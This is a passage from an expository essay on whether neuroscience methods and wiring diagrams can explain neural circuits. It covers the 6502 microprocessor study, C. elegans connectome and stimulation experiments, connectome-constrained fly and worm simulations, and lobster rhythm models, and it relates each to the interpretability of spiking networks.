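They then used Granger causality to measure functional connectivity between the regional averages. Signal X "Granger-causes" signal Y if the past of X improves a forecast of Y that already uses Y's own past. The analysis correctly found that the decoder influences the status bits and that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But it also found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence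 on the registers.

The last method, dimensionality reduction, approximates the activity of all 3,510 transistors as weighted sums of a few time courses. Jonas and Kording used six because they judged that number gave the most interpretable results. One followed the chip's clock, another followed the opposite phase of the clock, and a third followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The method therefore found real variables in the chip, but Jonas and Kording recognized them only by comparing the time courses with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. The clock and read-write signals also reveal very little about how the chip computes.

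### What the chip implies for the state-machine claim

The 6502 has the properties that are supposed to make spiking networks transparent. Its signals are binary, it is deterministic, and the simulation exposes all of its state. Jonas and Kording describe it as implementing a finite state machine. It fits this description better than a spiking network does, because a spiking network's membrane potentials can take many values between spikes.

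The chip's state was fully readable, and anyone could have traced an output back through the transistors or simulated the effect of any lesion. But the methods didn't produce a short description of how the chip works, even though one exists and can be taught in an undergraduate course. So discrete signals, determinism and complete recordings are not enough to make a system's algorithm apparent.

Listing the chip's states would not have helped either. The three registers in the clustering analysis hold eight bits each, so they alone have $2^{24}$ joint states, or about 16.8 million. A complete state diagram would also need separate transitions for the 65,536 pairs of bytes the chip can add. Only someone who had already noticed that the circuit adds could summarize those transitions as "add the two numbers."

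The experiment didn't include a dense network for comparison, so it doesn't show that spiking networks are harder to interpret than dense ones. Jonas and Kording also discarded some of the data available to them. Their spike trains show when a transistor switched on but not how long it stayed on, a bit like recording a neuron's spikes without its membrane potential. They chose this format because it comes closest to the data neuroscientists usually have.

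The lesion results call for caution in studies of trained spiking networks. When De Laet and colleagues silenced the filters relevant to a class, accuracy dropped. This drop is a causal effect, but it doesn't establish what the filters compute. A filter that matters for recognizing zebras could be a stripe detector that also matters for a class missing from the dataset, just as a carry circuit matters for games that nobody has tested.

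### How far the comparison carries

*Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (Schilling, Sedley and colleagues, 2022) defends checking methods on a known system, while acknowledging the objection that brains aren't computers. Stanford University's commentary on the experiment, *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, notes that nobody knows whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules like the chip's. If it doesn't, a method's failure to find such a hierarchy in the chip matters less, but there may also be no description of the brain as short as the chip's.

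Lesions and tuning curves should be more informative in trained networks than in the 6502 chip, because a trained network stores what it has learned in its own weights. The 6502 reads its games from memory, so its transistors contain nothing specific to Donkey Kong, and no lesion study could have found a Donkey Kong circuit.

Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, give another reason to expect more from neurons than from transistors. Firing rates can't be negative, and activity costs energy. Suppose two neurons have to represent two independent quantities, $x$ and $y$, which each vary evenly between 0 and 1. If each neuron represents one of them, their average total activity is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The neurons could also represent the mixtures

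$$\frac{x+y}{\sqrt{2}} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{y-x}{\sqrt{2}}$$

which contain the same information. But the second mixture can fall to −0.71, so that neuron needs a constant 0.71 on top to keep its rate from going negative. The average total activity is then 1.41. A network that has to economize on activity will therefore tend to give each neuron one meaning. The 6502's designers had no such reason to make single transistors meaningful.

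Under these pressures, the tuning of single neurons can reveal which algorithm a network uses. Whittington and Dorrell discuss a small ReLU network that sorts four points into two classes. Seen from above, the points are the corners of a square, and diagonally opposite corners belong to the same class, so no straight line separates the classes. But one class also sits slightly higher than the other. When the difference in height is large, the network uses the height and needs only two hidden neurons, but when it is small, the network uses four, one for each point. An observer can tell from the hidden neurons which solution the network found. Whittington and Dorrell show that the energy costs of the two solutions can explain the switch.

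Whittington and Dorrell admit that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated". Their result for two quantities requires, roughly, that most combinations of high and low values occur in the data. Their work also isn't an argument for spikes. They guess that spiking is among the biological details that usually play a lesser role in determining the algorithm, and a dense network with ReLU units and a penalty on activity has both properties they consider important.

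In *Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions*, Krauss and Schilling (2020) think Jonas and Kording's analysis of the chip lacked hypotheses. Someone who suspected that the chip does arithmetic could have searched it for one-bit adders. An adder takes two bits and a carry as inputs. Its sum output is 1 if an odd number of inputs are 1, and its carry output is 1 if at least two are. With complete recordings and a wiring diagram, a program could look for neighboring wires that follow both rules in all eight input combinations. None of Jonas and Kording's methods searches for anything so specific.

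Jonas and Kording largely agree. They say that better theories would have helped, and that they would have learned more from lesions if they could have controlled which instructions the chip was executing. But Krauss and Schilling doubt that testing one verbal hypothesis after another would ever be enough, and want researchers to build models that can perform the task.

Goodman's analysis of the sound-location network supports the case for starting with hypotheses. Two old theories of hearing offered possible explanations of what the hidden neurons might be doing, and one was close to correct. An analyst of a spiking language model has no comparable list of mechanisms to look for.

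### How engineers recovered the same chip

People who knew digital logic had already reverse-engineered the 6502 processor. The simulation came from the Visual6502 project, which Jonas and Kording describe. The team dissolved the packaging of several chips in hot sulfuric acid and photographed the silicon through microscopes in 72 overlapping sections. They then traced the layers of metal and silicon, partly with software and partly by hand, to produce a complete list of transistors and connections.

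The photographs didn't capture one layer of the chip, so the team couldn't see another 1,018 transistors, which pull up the voltage on a wire. The team worked out where these transistors had to be from the rest of the circuit. The finished reconstruction runs the original games.

The Visual6502 team produced a working copy of the chip from still photographs, while the neuroscience methods yielded little insight from complete recordings of its activity. The team knew exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs, and enough about such circuits to fill in a missing layer. The team's success supports the view that the chip was understandable and the methods were inadequate.

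But the two projects had different goals. Visual6502 recovered the processor's wiring and produced a working copy, which doesn't by itself show how the processor is organized. Jonas and Kording started with that copy and couldn't work out the organization with their methods. Engineers can do so because they already know what registers, decoders and adders look like.

### Known wiring, unknown neurons

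The Visual6502 team knew how each component of the chip responds to its input, but a map of a nervous system shows only which neurons connect to each other. Suppose a neuron excites itself through a connection with a weight of 0.9, and multiplies whatever it receives by an unknown gain. If the gain is 1, its activity shrinks by 10% at every step, so the effect of past input gradually fades. If the gain is 1.2, its activity grows by 8% at every step until something stops it. The map is the same in both cases, but a recording of two consecutive steps would reveal the gain, which could then be used with the map to predict the neuron's later activity.

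Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this problem in simulated networks. One network, the teacher, stands in for the animal. A second network, the student, has the same connections but not the teacher's gains and other neuron settings. Training adjusts the student's settings until the student reproduces the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar then tested whether it also predicted the activity of the others. Two of the teachers had the wiring of real fly circuits, one that controls movement in larvae and one that keeps track of heading in adults.

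The wiring alone often did not determine the activity, even when the network had to perform a particular task. Student networks with the same wiring could do the task with different dynamics. According to the preprint of *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, recordings from a small subset of neurons can remove this ambiguity. The theory can also be used to choose which neurons to record first.

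The number of neurons someone has to record depends on how many dimensions the network's activity has, not on the network's size. The linear network described earlier has 5,000 neurons, but its activity has only six dimensions, so the number to record would depend on those six. When the student didn't know the wiring, it couldn't predict the unrecorded neurons. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar make a good case that a wiring diagram is valuable, but mostly in combination with recordings.

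Knowledge of the task can sometimes replace recordings. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) combined task knowledge with a map of the connections between neurons to predict activity in part of the fly brain. They found that this strategy is more likely to work when neurons have few connections.

Other tests with known answers also show that reconstruction works best when there are few unknowns. *Fine-Grained System Identification of Nonlinear Neural Circuits* (2021) used training data from simulated circuits to recover their structure. With enough data, this worked for every circuit when there were about 500 possible connections to estimate. The study tried up to 4,219 possible connections, and for some circuits success depended heavily on keeping the number low.

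*Stimulation-mediated reverse engineering of silent neural networks* (2023) fed real recordings from electrode arrays into simulated circuits of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, then estimated the connections from the activity. The algorithm improved the estimates for six groups of connections, but the improvement was statistically significant for only three (weak inhibitory, weak excitatory and medium excitatory).

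All of this matters less for a spiking network in software, because the file that defines it lists every threshold and leak along with the weights. Neuromorphic hardware can be more like an animal, in that the exact parameters of its neurons may be unknown. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) explains that neurons with very different internal parameters can behave the same in isolation but respond very differently to the same disturbance. It adds that small manufacturing differences between transistors cause the same problem in neuromorphic hardware. Someone who has only the wiring diagram of such a chip may therefore have to measure the individual neurons before they can predict what an intervention will do.

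### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

Predicting a neuron's activity is a fairly demanding test for a model. Behaving like the animal is a much easier one. In 2026 the neurotechnology company Eon Systems claimed to have "uploaded" a fly's brain and published a video of it steering a virtual fly's body. About two weeks later, Brunton and colleagues (2026) replied with *The digital sphinx*, which describes a simulated fly that walks realistically with the brain of a worm. They had begun the project months before.

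The fixed middle part of the model consists of the 302 neurons of the nematode worm *C. elegans* and their connections. Sensory signals from the fly's body go into the worm network, and an artificial neural network translates the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's leg muscles. Reinforcement learning, a kind of trial-and-error training, adjusts the artificial network until the body reproduces the leg movements of a walking fly.

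It isn't very surprising that this works. Suppose each leg swings back and forth in the same rhythm but with its own timing $\varphi$. Then

$$\sin(\omega t + \varphi) = \cos\varphi \, \sin \omega t + \sin\varphi \, \cos \omega t$$

so a trained network that receives any two versions of the rhythm, a quarter of a cycle apart, can produce the movement of any leg by multiplying them by two numbers and adding the results. The source of the rhythm doesn't matter. It could come from the worm's circuits, or from the fly's own moving legs, whose sensory signals pass through the worm network. (Real walking is more complicated than this, but the artificial network can also do more than multiply and add.)

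Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network could replace the worm's wiring "equally well", because all the learning happens in the artificial network. But they didn't test this. In a report published with the paper, one of the three reviewers asked them to replace the worm's wiring with a random network, a shuffled version of itself, or some other simple system. The published version is still the original preprint, without these controls. It shows that a model with the wrong brain can walk, but not how much the worm's wiring contributed.

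The other two reviewers also agreed with the warning, but one noted that worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so their wiring may contain circuits that are useful for any rhythmic movement. The other made a similar point, doubted that the model is as meaningless as its creators say, and suspected that the trick would be harder with behavior that isn't rhythmic, such as navigating by sight.

Outside researchers had the same concern about Eon's fly. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said that any random network connected to the fly body this way might make it walk. Eon had published too little for anyone to check. Its head of engineering, Philip Shiu, accepted that the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

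Researchers who build models from an animal's real wiring can include controls. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) compares three versions of a model of the fly's visual system with 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. One uses the real wiring, one is wired at random, and one is rewired so that every neuron keeps its number of connections. All three have the same number of neurons, connections and trainable parameters. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the wiring of a fly's whole brain to build a controller for a simulated fly, and report that the controller learned from less experience than the alternatives they tried. This is evidence that the wiring is useful for learning, but not that the trained model works the way a fly does.

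The sphinx shows why matching behavior doesn't validate an explanation. Its walking is consistent with the claim that it walks because it has the wiring of a fly, but that claim is false. Similarly, accurate predictions from a spiking network that imitates the brain's layout, such as NeuCube, wouldn't show that its modules do what the corresponding brain regions do. A useful control would be to shuffle the positions of the neurons, retrain the network, and see whether the accuracy and the extracted rules change.

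One reviewer asked how Brunton's team could have discovered that their model was wrong if they hadn't known from the start. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* suggests testing a model on interventions it never saw in training. Sourmpis and colleagues built two reference networks with very different wiring but similar activity, so matching the activity wasn't enough to identify the right wiring. They then trained other networks to imitate the reference networks and compared how well they predicted the effects of disturbing the originals. Networks with more realistic biological constraints did better than standard ones. To test a simulated fly in a similar way, researchers could silence one of its neurons and the matching neuron in a real fly, then compare how the two walk. This wouldn't work for the sphinx, because its worm neurons have no counterparts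 in a fly.

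## What the complete wiring diagram of the nematode has and has not explained

The worm whose wiring Brunton's team put into a fly's body is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a nematode about a millimeter long. In 1986, biologists published a map of nearly all the connections between its 302 neurons, the first such map, or connectome, for any animal. They made it by cutting worms into very thin slices and following each neuron from slice to slice under an electron microscope. The map shows both chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a transmitter that excites or inhibits another, and gap junctions, which let current flow directly between two neurons.

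The original map left a large gap among the neurons of the ventral nerve cord, which runs along the belly. According to a 2011 revision, *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, previous attempts to fill the gap had assumed without justification that a few neurons were typical of the rest. Wiring also differs between individual worms. *Neural Interactome* reports that more than 75% of connections recur from one animal to the next, so even a perfect map of one worm only approximates the wiring of another.

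### A reflex and an atlas

If you touch a worm gently on the head, it backs away, and if you touch its tail, it moves forward. In the 1980s Martin Chalfie and colleagues worked out why by using the wiring diagram and killing chosen neurons with a laser. Touch-sensitive neurons in the front half of the body connect to neurons that drive backward movement, including a pair called AVD. Those in the rear half connect to neurons that drive forward movement. When the front touch neurons are killed, the worm no longer reacts to a touch on the head but still reacts to one on the tail.

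This account traces the causes of the reflex and predicts the effects of lesions in only a few sentences, but it covers only the reflex. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* that AVD's activity correlates with backward movement when a stimulus triggers the movement, but not when the worm backs up spontaneously.

Biologists also know a lot about what single neurons in the worm's head do. Atanas, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, recorded from worms that were free to crawl. They measured calcium, which rises when a neuron is active, along with the worm's velocity, head bending and feeding. They then described each neuron with a rule that, slightly rearranged, is

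$$x[t] = \beta\, x[t-1] + (1-\beta)\, d\, (c_1 \times \text{velocity} + c_2 \times \text{head bend} + c_3 \times \text{feeding})$$

Here $x$ is the neuron's activity above its baseline, and $d$ has one value when the worm moves forward and another when it moves backward. This is the leaky sum from the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, with behavior as the input and no threshold. A neuron with a small $\beta$ follows the worm's current behavior, while one with a large $\beta$ averages over the worm's recent behavior. Among neurons that track velocity, the weight of a past movement took between 0.9 and 31.7 seconds to halve.

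Atanas and colleagues used 40 worms whose neurons they could identify by color to make an atlas of 78 of the 80 classes of neuron in the head. (Most classes are a left-right pair.) In a separate group of 14 worms, 59% of the recorded neurons tracked at least one behavior, and about a third of those tracked more than one, rather like the polysemantic neurons of artificial networks. The meaning of a neuron's activity can also depend on what else the worm is doing. When the worm moves forward, the RMDD neurons are more active during head bends toward the back, but when it reverses, they are more active during bends toward the belly.

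The rule describes a correlation, so a neuron whose activity tracks velocity might be causing the movement or sensing it. Atanas and colleagues tested some of the neurons directly. Silencing several that track velocity changed the worms' velocity, and stimulating the ASG neurons, which are active during backward movement, made worms reverse.

The atlas also shows that these roles can change. Between 24% and 31% of the neurons that tracked behavior changed how they did so within a single recording, and often several changed at once. In worms that received a one-second pulse of painful heat, 35% changed, compared with 24% in worms that did not. The anatomical wiring probably did not change much in those few minutes, so the same diagram has to be compatible with several sets of roles.

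### Activity that the wiring did not predict

In 2021 a team led by Eviatar Yemini introduced a coloring method for identifying neurons in living worms, and used it to compare wiring with activity. The team recorded immobilized worms as they tasted salt and smelled two odors, then checked whether pairs of neurons with more synapses between them had more strongly correlated activity, a measure of functional connectivity. In the head, the number of chemical synapses accounted for 0.5% of the variation in these correlations, and the number of gap junctions for 2.8%. Yemini told The Transmitter, in *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, that the result was very controversial. Some colleagues could not believe it, while others thought it was no stranger than the difference between hardware and software. An independent team replicated the result the following year.

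Atanas and colleagues did find that wired pairs were more strongly correlated than unwired ones, especially if gap junctions joined them. The two results are compatible because wiring can affect the average correlation while being a poor predictor of the correlation in a particular pair. Suppose the average correlation is 0.3 for wired pairs and 0.2 for unwired pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both groups, and 9% of pairs are wired. Knowing whether a pair is wired would then account for less than 1% of the variation.

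Correlations are also a poor guide to causes, since two neurons may be active together only because a third drives both. Randi and colleagues therefore stimulated neurons one at a time, using a laser focused to the size of a single neuron, and recorded how the other neurons in the head responded. They did this every 30 seconds, for up to 40 minutes per worm, in 113 immobilized worms. Counting each direction as a separate pair, they measured 23,433 pairs, about two-thirds of all the pairs in the head. Of these, only 1,310 (6%) passed a strict test for a reliable response.

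Directly wired pairs of neurons were more likely to respond than others, but many of them reliably did not. To predict responses from the wiring, Randi and colleagues built a simulation that included indirect routes. They used synapse counts to set the strength of each connection, gene expression to guess whether it was excitatory or inhibitory, and standard assumptions about timing. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to respond more, but across all pairs, the predictions were less accurate than guessing the average response every time.

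The predictions are poor partly because the wiring diagram doesn't show whether a connection excites or inhibits, and gene expression can be a misleading guide to which it does. For example, the AFD neurons have the machinery to inhibit the AIY neurons with glutamate, but excite them because they also release a neuropeptide. When Randi and colleagues fitted the strengths and signs to their measurements, using only the connections in the diagram, the predictions improved but remained poor.

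Neuropeptides are small protein-like molecules that can drift away from the neuron that releases them and act on any neuron with the right receptor, even if no synapse joins the two. The clearest case in the experiment is a neuron called RID, which has only a few, weak outgoing connections. Stimulating RID activated three types of neuron that it has no synapses with (URX, ADL and AWB). The shortest routes through the wiring from RID to these neurons take two or three steps and rely on single contacts that appear in only one of four mapped worms. All three types have receptors for peptides that RID releases. The responses shrank or disappeared in mutant worms with defective neuropeptide release.

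Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that passed a signal in normal worms but not in the mutants. They consider this a lower bound, since many pairs probably communicate through both synapses and peptides. But 53 is only 4% of the pairs that reliably responded, and the simulation still predicted the mutants' responses poorly, so missing peptides are unlikely to be the main reason it failed.

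Some of the mismatch may come from the experiment itself. The genetic changes that made it possible slowed the worms' crawling to 0.02 to 0.03 millimeters per second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms, and their neurons may have signaled differently too. The responses also varied from trial to trial and from worm to worm, sometimes even in sign. Still, the measured responses predicted the spontaneous activity of other worms better than the wiring did, so they reflect something real that the wiring-based model missed.

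### Different modules and different hubs

Even if wiring can't predict how one neuron responds to another, it might still show how the network is organized. *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (Dvali, Seguin and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing two networks of the same 188 head neurons. In the wiring network, two neurons are linked if at least one synapse or gap junction joins them. In the signaling network, they are linked if one reliably responded when Randi and colleagues stimulated the other.

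| | Wiring | Signaling |
|---|---|---|
| Links | 3,250 | 1,151 |
| Modules | 20 | 6 |
| How much more likely left-right partners are to share a module than be in different ones | 38 times | 2 times |
| Typical hub | neuron between the senses and the muscles | any type, including sensory and motor neurons |

In each network, a statistical method grouped neurons with similar patterns of links into modules. Of the 17 neurons in one signaling module, 15 belong to the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, and also share a module in the wiring. This overlap makes sense because only two synaptic connections join the pharynx to the rest of the nervous system. Most other signaling modules mix neurons from many wiring modules. The overall match between the two groupings was 0.105, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means identical groupings.

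The hubs hardly match either. Hubs are neurons that have many links and link to each other. The signaling network has 16 of them, and only two, the pair called AVE, are also hubs in the wiring. Someone who used the diagram to choose the most influential neurons would have missed the other 14.

Dvali and colleagues found that neurons with more measurements tended to have more signaling links, but this was not enough to explain which neurons became hubs. They also confirmed that the wiring network still had more modules than the signaling network when both had the same density of links.

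However, according to *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, recordings have linked hubs in the wiring to correlations across the whole brain, and inhibiting several hubs at once disrupts those correlations. So the hubs matter for coordinated activity, even if stimulating one alone often has little reliable effect on other neurons.

### A model that needs the real wiring

The best evidence in favor of the wiring diagram comes from *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* (Creamer, Leifer and Pillow, 2024). The researchers fitted a model to recordings from the stimulation experiment. In their model, each neuron's next activity is a weighted sum of current activity plus noise, and a weight between two neurons can be nonzero only if the wiring diagram shows a connection between them. They estimated the values of these weights from the recordings.

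Creamer and colleagues then simulated the stimulation of each neuron and compared the results with responses in worms they had not used to fit the model. The model predicted these responses 92% as well as one group of worms predicted another. If the correlation between groups were 0.5, for example, the model's would be 0.46. The model also predicted responses between neurons with no direct connection, by passing signals through the neurons between them. It did much worse when they scrambled the wiring but kept the same number of connections. Adding connections that the diagram lacks did not improve its predictions.

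To see how this fits with the earlier failures, take three neurons. A excites B and C with a strength of 1, and C also connects to B. If C inhibits B with a strength of 1, stimulating A has no lasting effect on B, because the direct and indirect signals cancel. If C excites B instead, B receives a signal of 2. The wiring diagram is the same in both cases, and in the first one A and B look unconnected even though a synapse joins them. In a linear network with a matrix of connection strengths $W$, the total lasting effect of one neuron on another is an entry of

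$$W + W^2 + W^3 + \dots$$

as long as the sum converges. The first term is the direct connection, the second collects all routes with two steps, and so on. The wiring diagram shows which entries of $W$ are zero, while Randi and colleagues measured something closer to the whole sum.

The diagram is still useful for showing which neurons are not connected. It rules out a direct connection for 91% of the 35,156 ordered pairs of head neurons, a strong constraint that a scrambled diagram applies to the wrong pairs. But each of the remaining 3,250 connections could excite or inhibit, which leaves about $10^{978}$ possible combinations even before considering strengths or timing. Creamer and colleagues used the recordings to fill in what the diagram leaves out. This agrees with the simulations of wiring-constrained networks in the previous section, where wiring became informative once it was combined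 with recordings.

It is less clear why fitting the weights worked so much better for Creamer and colleagues than for Randi and colleagues. Creamer and colleagues modeled the noisy activity itself, while the earlier fit relied on simplifying assumptions. They also compared their predictions with how reproducible the responses were, which is a fairer but more lenient standard when worms vary a lot.

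The model's success doesn't show that neuropeptides are unimportant. Creamer told The Transmitter that they may matter a lot for particular connections, and that variation between worms may hide some of their effects. A fitted model could also predict a response correctly but wrongly attribute it to a chain of synapses when a peptide carried the signal. Hannes Buelow of the Albert Einstein College of Medicine, who was not involved in the work, raised a related problem, telling The Transmitter that researchers can't tell where the causality in the model comes from. He suggested testing the model on a part of the worm that biologists already understand fairly well, such as the sensory system.

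The worm's real wiring matters for predicting its activity, but this doesn't make it a good general-purpose network. *Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework* (Nichele, 2026) used worm connectomes as fixed networks and trained only a small output module to perform tasks. Randomized networks of the same size often did better than the real ones. This makes it more plausible that the digital sphinx could have walked with random wiring, although the benchmarks did not include walking.

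### Simulating the whole worm

The best-known attempt to simulate the worm is OpenWorm, an open-source project to build a complete virtual worm. According to Asterisk's *we can must and will simulate nematode brains*, the engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted on January 1, 2010 that he would simulate all 302 of the worm's neurons. By early 2011, he and Stephen Larson, a neuroscience student, had assembled the team that started the project.

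The project's 2026 roadmap (OpenWorm, 2026) describes a simulation with 302 neurons, 95 muscles and a soft body of about 100,000 particles in fluid. The neurons drive the muscles, which bend the body in waves. OpenWorm reports that the simulated worm's speed, curvature and wave frequency are within 15% of a real worm's. But the simulated neurons differ only in their connections, and the standard run lasts 15 milliseconds. A real worm at normal speed would move about two thousandths of a millimeter in that time. As of February 2026, the body sent no signals back to the neurons, so the simulated worm could not sense touch.

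OpenWorm aimed to replace the identical neurons with 128 distinct types by September 2026, and to add touch and 31,479 interactions between peptides and receptors by December. It planned to check the new neurons against the stimulation data from Randi and colleagues. This is a better test than realistic movement, because the digital sphinx also moves realistically.

BAAIWorm, a model from which OpenWorm plans to borrow descriptions of ion channels, already simulates a brain and body that influence each other. It has detailed neurons and a simulated environment, and it zigzags toward attractive targets much as real worms do. Other researchers simulate one circuit at a time. *A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025) covers a core group of neurons just upstream of the motor neurons, with input from more than a hundred others. It reproduces the seemingly random switching between forward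 and backward movement. A closely related paper, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, stimulates the simulated neurons one by one and compares the responses with those in real worms. Without input, the simulated circuit settles into a state that favors forward movement.

Some simulated worms move like real worms, and a fitted model predicts many of the head neurons' responses. Nobody seems to have combined the two in a simulation of all 302 neurons that correctly reproduces both the behavior and the effects of interventions. Haspel, Boyden and colleagues (2023), in *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, blame the slow progress on a lack of data. They think a single automated setup could record and stimulate about 50,000 worms a year, which would be plenty to stimulate all of the roughly 90,000 pairs of neurons.

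### How much of this applies to artificial networks

The worm is a poor example of a spiking network because most of its neurons use graded potentials, which are voltages that vary continuously instead of jumping in all-or-none pulses. Kunert, Shlizerman and Kutz (2013), in *Investigating dynamical properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome through full-network simulations*, report that researchers had consistently failed to find classical sodium spikes in its neurons. Later experiments found calcium-based spikes in a few, such as the AWA smell neurons, but the worm's signaling still more closely resembles that of a recurrent dense network. The worm therefore provides little evidence about whether spikes make a network easier or harder to interpret. This is partly why the lack of a full explanation after forty years with a complete map of its 302 neurons doesn't show that interpreting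 a spiking network with millions of neurons is hopeless.

The bigger difference is that researchers don't know the strength or sign of most of the worm's connections, see its activity only through a slow chemical signal, and have to combine data from animals that differ. A spiking network in software has none of these problems. Its parameters are all on file, it has no neuropeptides unless someone programs them in, and every copy is the same. An analyst therefore starts with the information that Creamer and colleagues had to estimate. For a fully connected layer, a diagram like the worm's would be useless without the weights, because it would show only that every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer.

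Indirect effects are among the difficulties that would remain even if biologists knew every parameter of the worm's nervous system. Signals combine and cancel along many routes, so the neurons with the most or strongest connections need not have the most influence. In a simulated network, an analyst can at least repeat the stimulation experiment for every pair of neurons. A network of 1,000 neurons has 999,000 ordered pairs, but a computer can easily cover them all by stimulating each neuron in turn and recording the others.

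But the resulting map would hold only for the state the network was in at the time. In a linear network, the sum above gives the effect of a stimulus regardless of the network's state. A spiking network has thresholds, so the effect depends on how close each neuron is to firing. In the opening example, the neuron's potential was 0.27 after the first leak and 0.732 after the third. An extra input of 0.3 makes it fire in the second case but not in the first. An analyst would have to repeat the experiment in many states and find out which ones matter. A similar problem arises in the worm. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* describes the worm's neurons with interactions that change with context, because a single fixed set does not capture them.

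Some neurons would have several roles even if we could read their potentials perfectly, and the same is true of polysemantic neurons in a spiking network. Atanas and colleagues measured the worm's behavior and still found neurons that combined velocity with feeding or changed what they tracked.

Finally, even a perfect simulation would not by itself be a short description. Haspel and colleagues, including Konrad Kording from the microprocessor study, write that "prediction is only the first step". They want a working simulation mainly so that researchers can experiment on it and describe what they find in terms such as decision-making and memory. Researchers with a trained spiking network already have the simulation and can start those experiments immediately. Judging by the touch reflex, they could begin with one behavior that has a clear trigger and response, and silence the neurons between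 them.

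## Circuits in crabs and flies that wiring diagrams helped to explain

Biologists understand a few circuits in other animals far better than they understand most of the worm's nervous system. The classic case is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. After decades of work, biologists know which of its neurons connect to which and largely how it produces its rhythms.

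### One rhythm from very different circuits

The ganglion's pyloric rhythm repeats about every second and a half in lobsters, with three groups of neurons firing in turn. The pacemaker group is one AB neuron electrically coupled to two PD neurons. It fires in bursts without needing rhythmic input, and each burst silences the other two groups, a single LP neuron and five to eight PY neurons. When the burst ends, LP recovers and fires, PY follows, and then the pacemaker silences both again.

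This is a short description of the algorithm, but it leaves out how strong each synapse has to be. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) investigated that by brute force. They reduced the circuit to three model neurons, one for each group, with seven synapses between them. Four of the synapses could have any of five strengths and the other three any of six, from no effect at all to strong enough to pin the receiving neuron's voltage in place. They also used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, all with realistic electrical behavior. The number of possible circuits was

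$$5^4 \times 6^3 \times (5 \times 5 \times 6) = 20{,}250{,}000$$

and they simulated every one. In 4,047,375 circuits (20%), the neurons fired in the right order. In 452,516 (2.2%), the rhythm also fell within the range of recordings from 99 lobsters on all of 15 features, such as the length of the cycle and of each burst.

Those 452,516 circuits have very little in common. All 150 combinations of model neurons appear among them, and six of the seven synapses cover the full range of strengths. The exception is the synapse from LP to PY, which is weak in nearly all the circuits and in real animals. Prinz and colleagues also applied a stricter standard, picking one circuit with a medium pace and keeping only those within 10% of it on every feature. Most of the synapse strengths still varied over the whole range among the 633 circuits that remained.

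Circuits with identical synapses can also produce different rhythms. In one set of examples, all the circuits had the same synaptic strengths but different versions of the neurons. One produced a normal rhythm, in another PY fired before LP, and in a third the pacemaker never fired.

So such a circuit can't be understood by looking at its parameters one at a time. Suppose a signal passes through two neurons, and the circuit works if their gains multiply to about 1. One animal has gains of 4 and 0.25, and another has 0.25 and 4. Both circuits work, but averaging them gives two gains of 2.125, which multiply to about 4.5. A biologist who measured the first gain in some animals and the second in others would end up with a circuit that no animal has and that doesn't work. Goaillard et al. (2009) avoided this by measuring several parameters and the rhythm together in individual crabs. Some of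 the relationships they found fitted the existing account of the circuit, while others were counterintuitive.

The simulations show that very different circuits could produce the same rhythm, but not that real lobsters vary this much. Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, in *Models wagging the dog*, used their own experiments and models to dispute the inference from the simulations to real animals. Prinz and colleagues do cite measurements in which the same identified neuron had severalfold different densities of ion channels in different animals. They also note that real circuits have to keep working when hormones and other modulators change them, which might rule out many of the 452,516 simulated circuits.

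Using the same model, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* started from 100 different circuits with similar output and found that the rhythm tolerates changes to synapses better than changes to the neurons' electrical properties. Wiring diagrams omit those electrical properties, which limits how well they can explain the rhythm.

The lobster models also suggest that even a complete list of the weights would be a poor explanation, because the exact strengths describe only one of the working circuits. The short description of a pacemaker and two groups that recover from inhibition applies to all of them.

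### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The fruit fly has several thousand times as many neurons as the stomatogastric ganglion. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned a map of an adult fly's brain into a spiking network of 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, all with the same threshold, leak and delay. The weight of each connection is its number of synapses times a constant, and it is negative if the sending neuron's predicted transmitter is inhibitory. That constant is the model's only free parameter, and the model is not trained. According to its equations, about 160 excitatory synapses have to be active at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

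Shiu and colleagues first tested the model on feeding. A hungry fly extends its proboscis when it tastes sugar. Biologists already knew which neurons sense the sugar and that a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis. Activating the sugar neurons in the model made MN9 fire in every simulation. After the researchers shuffled the weights, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations.

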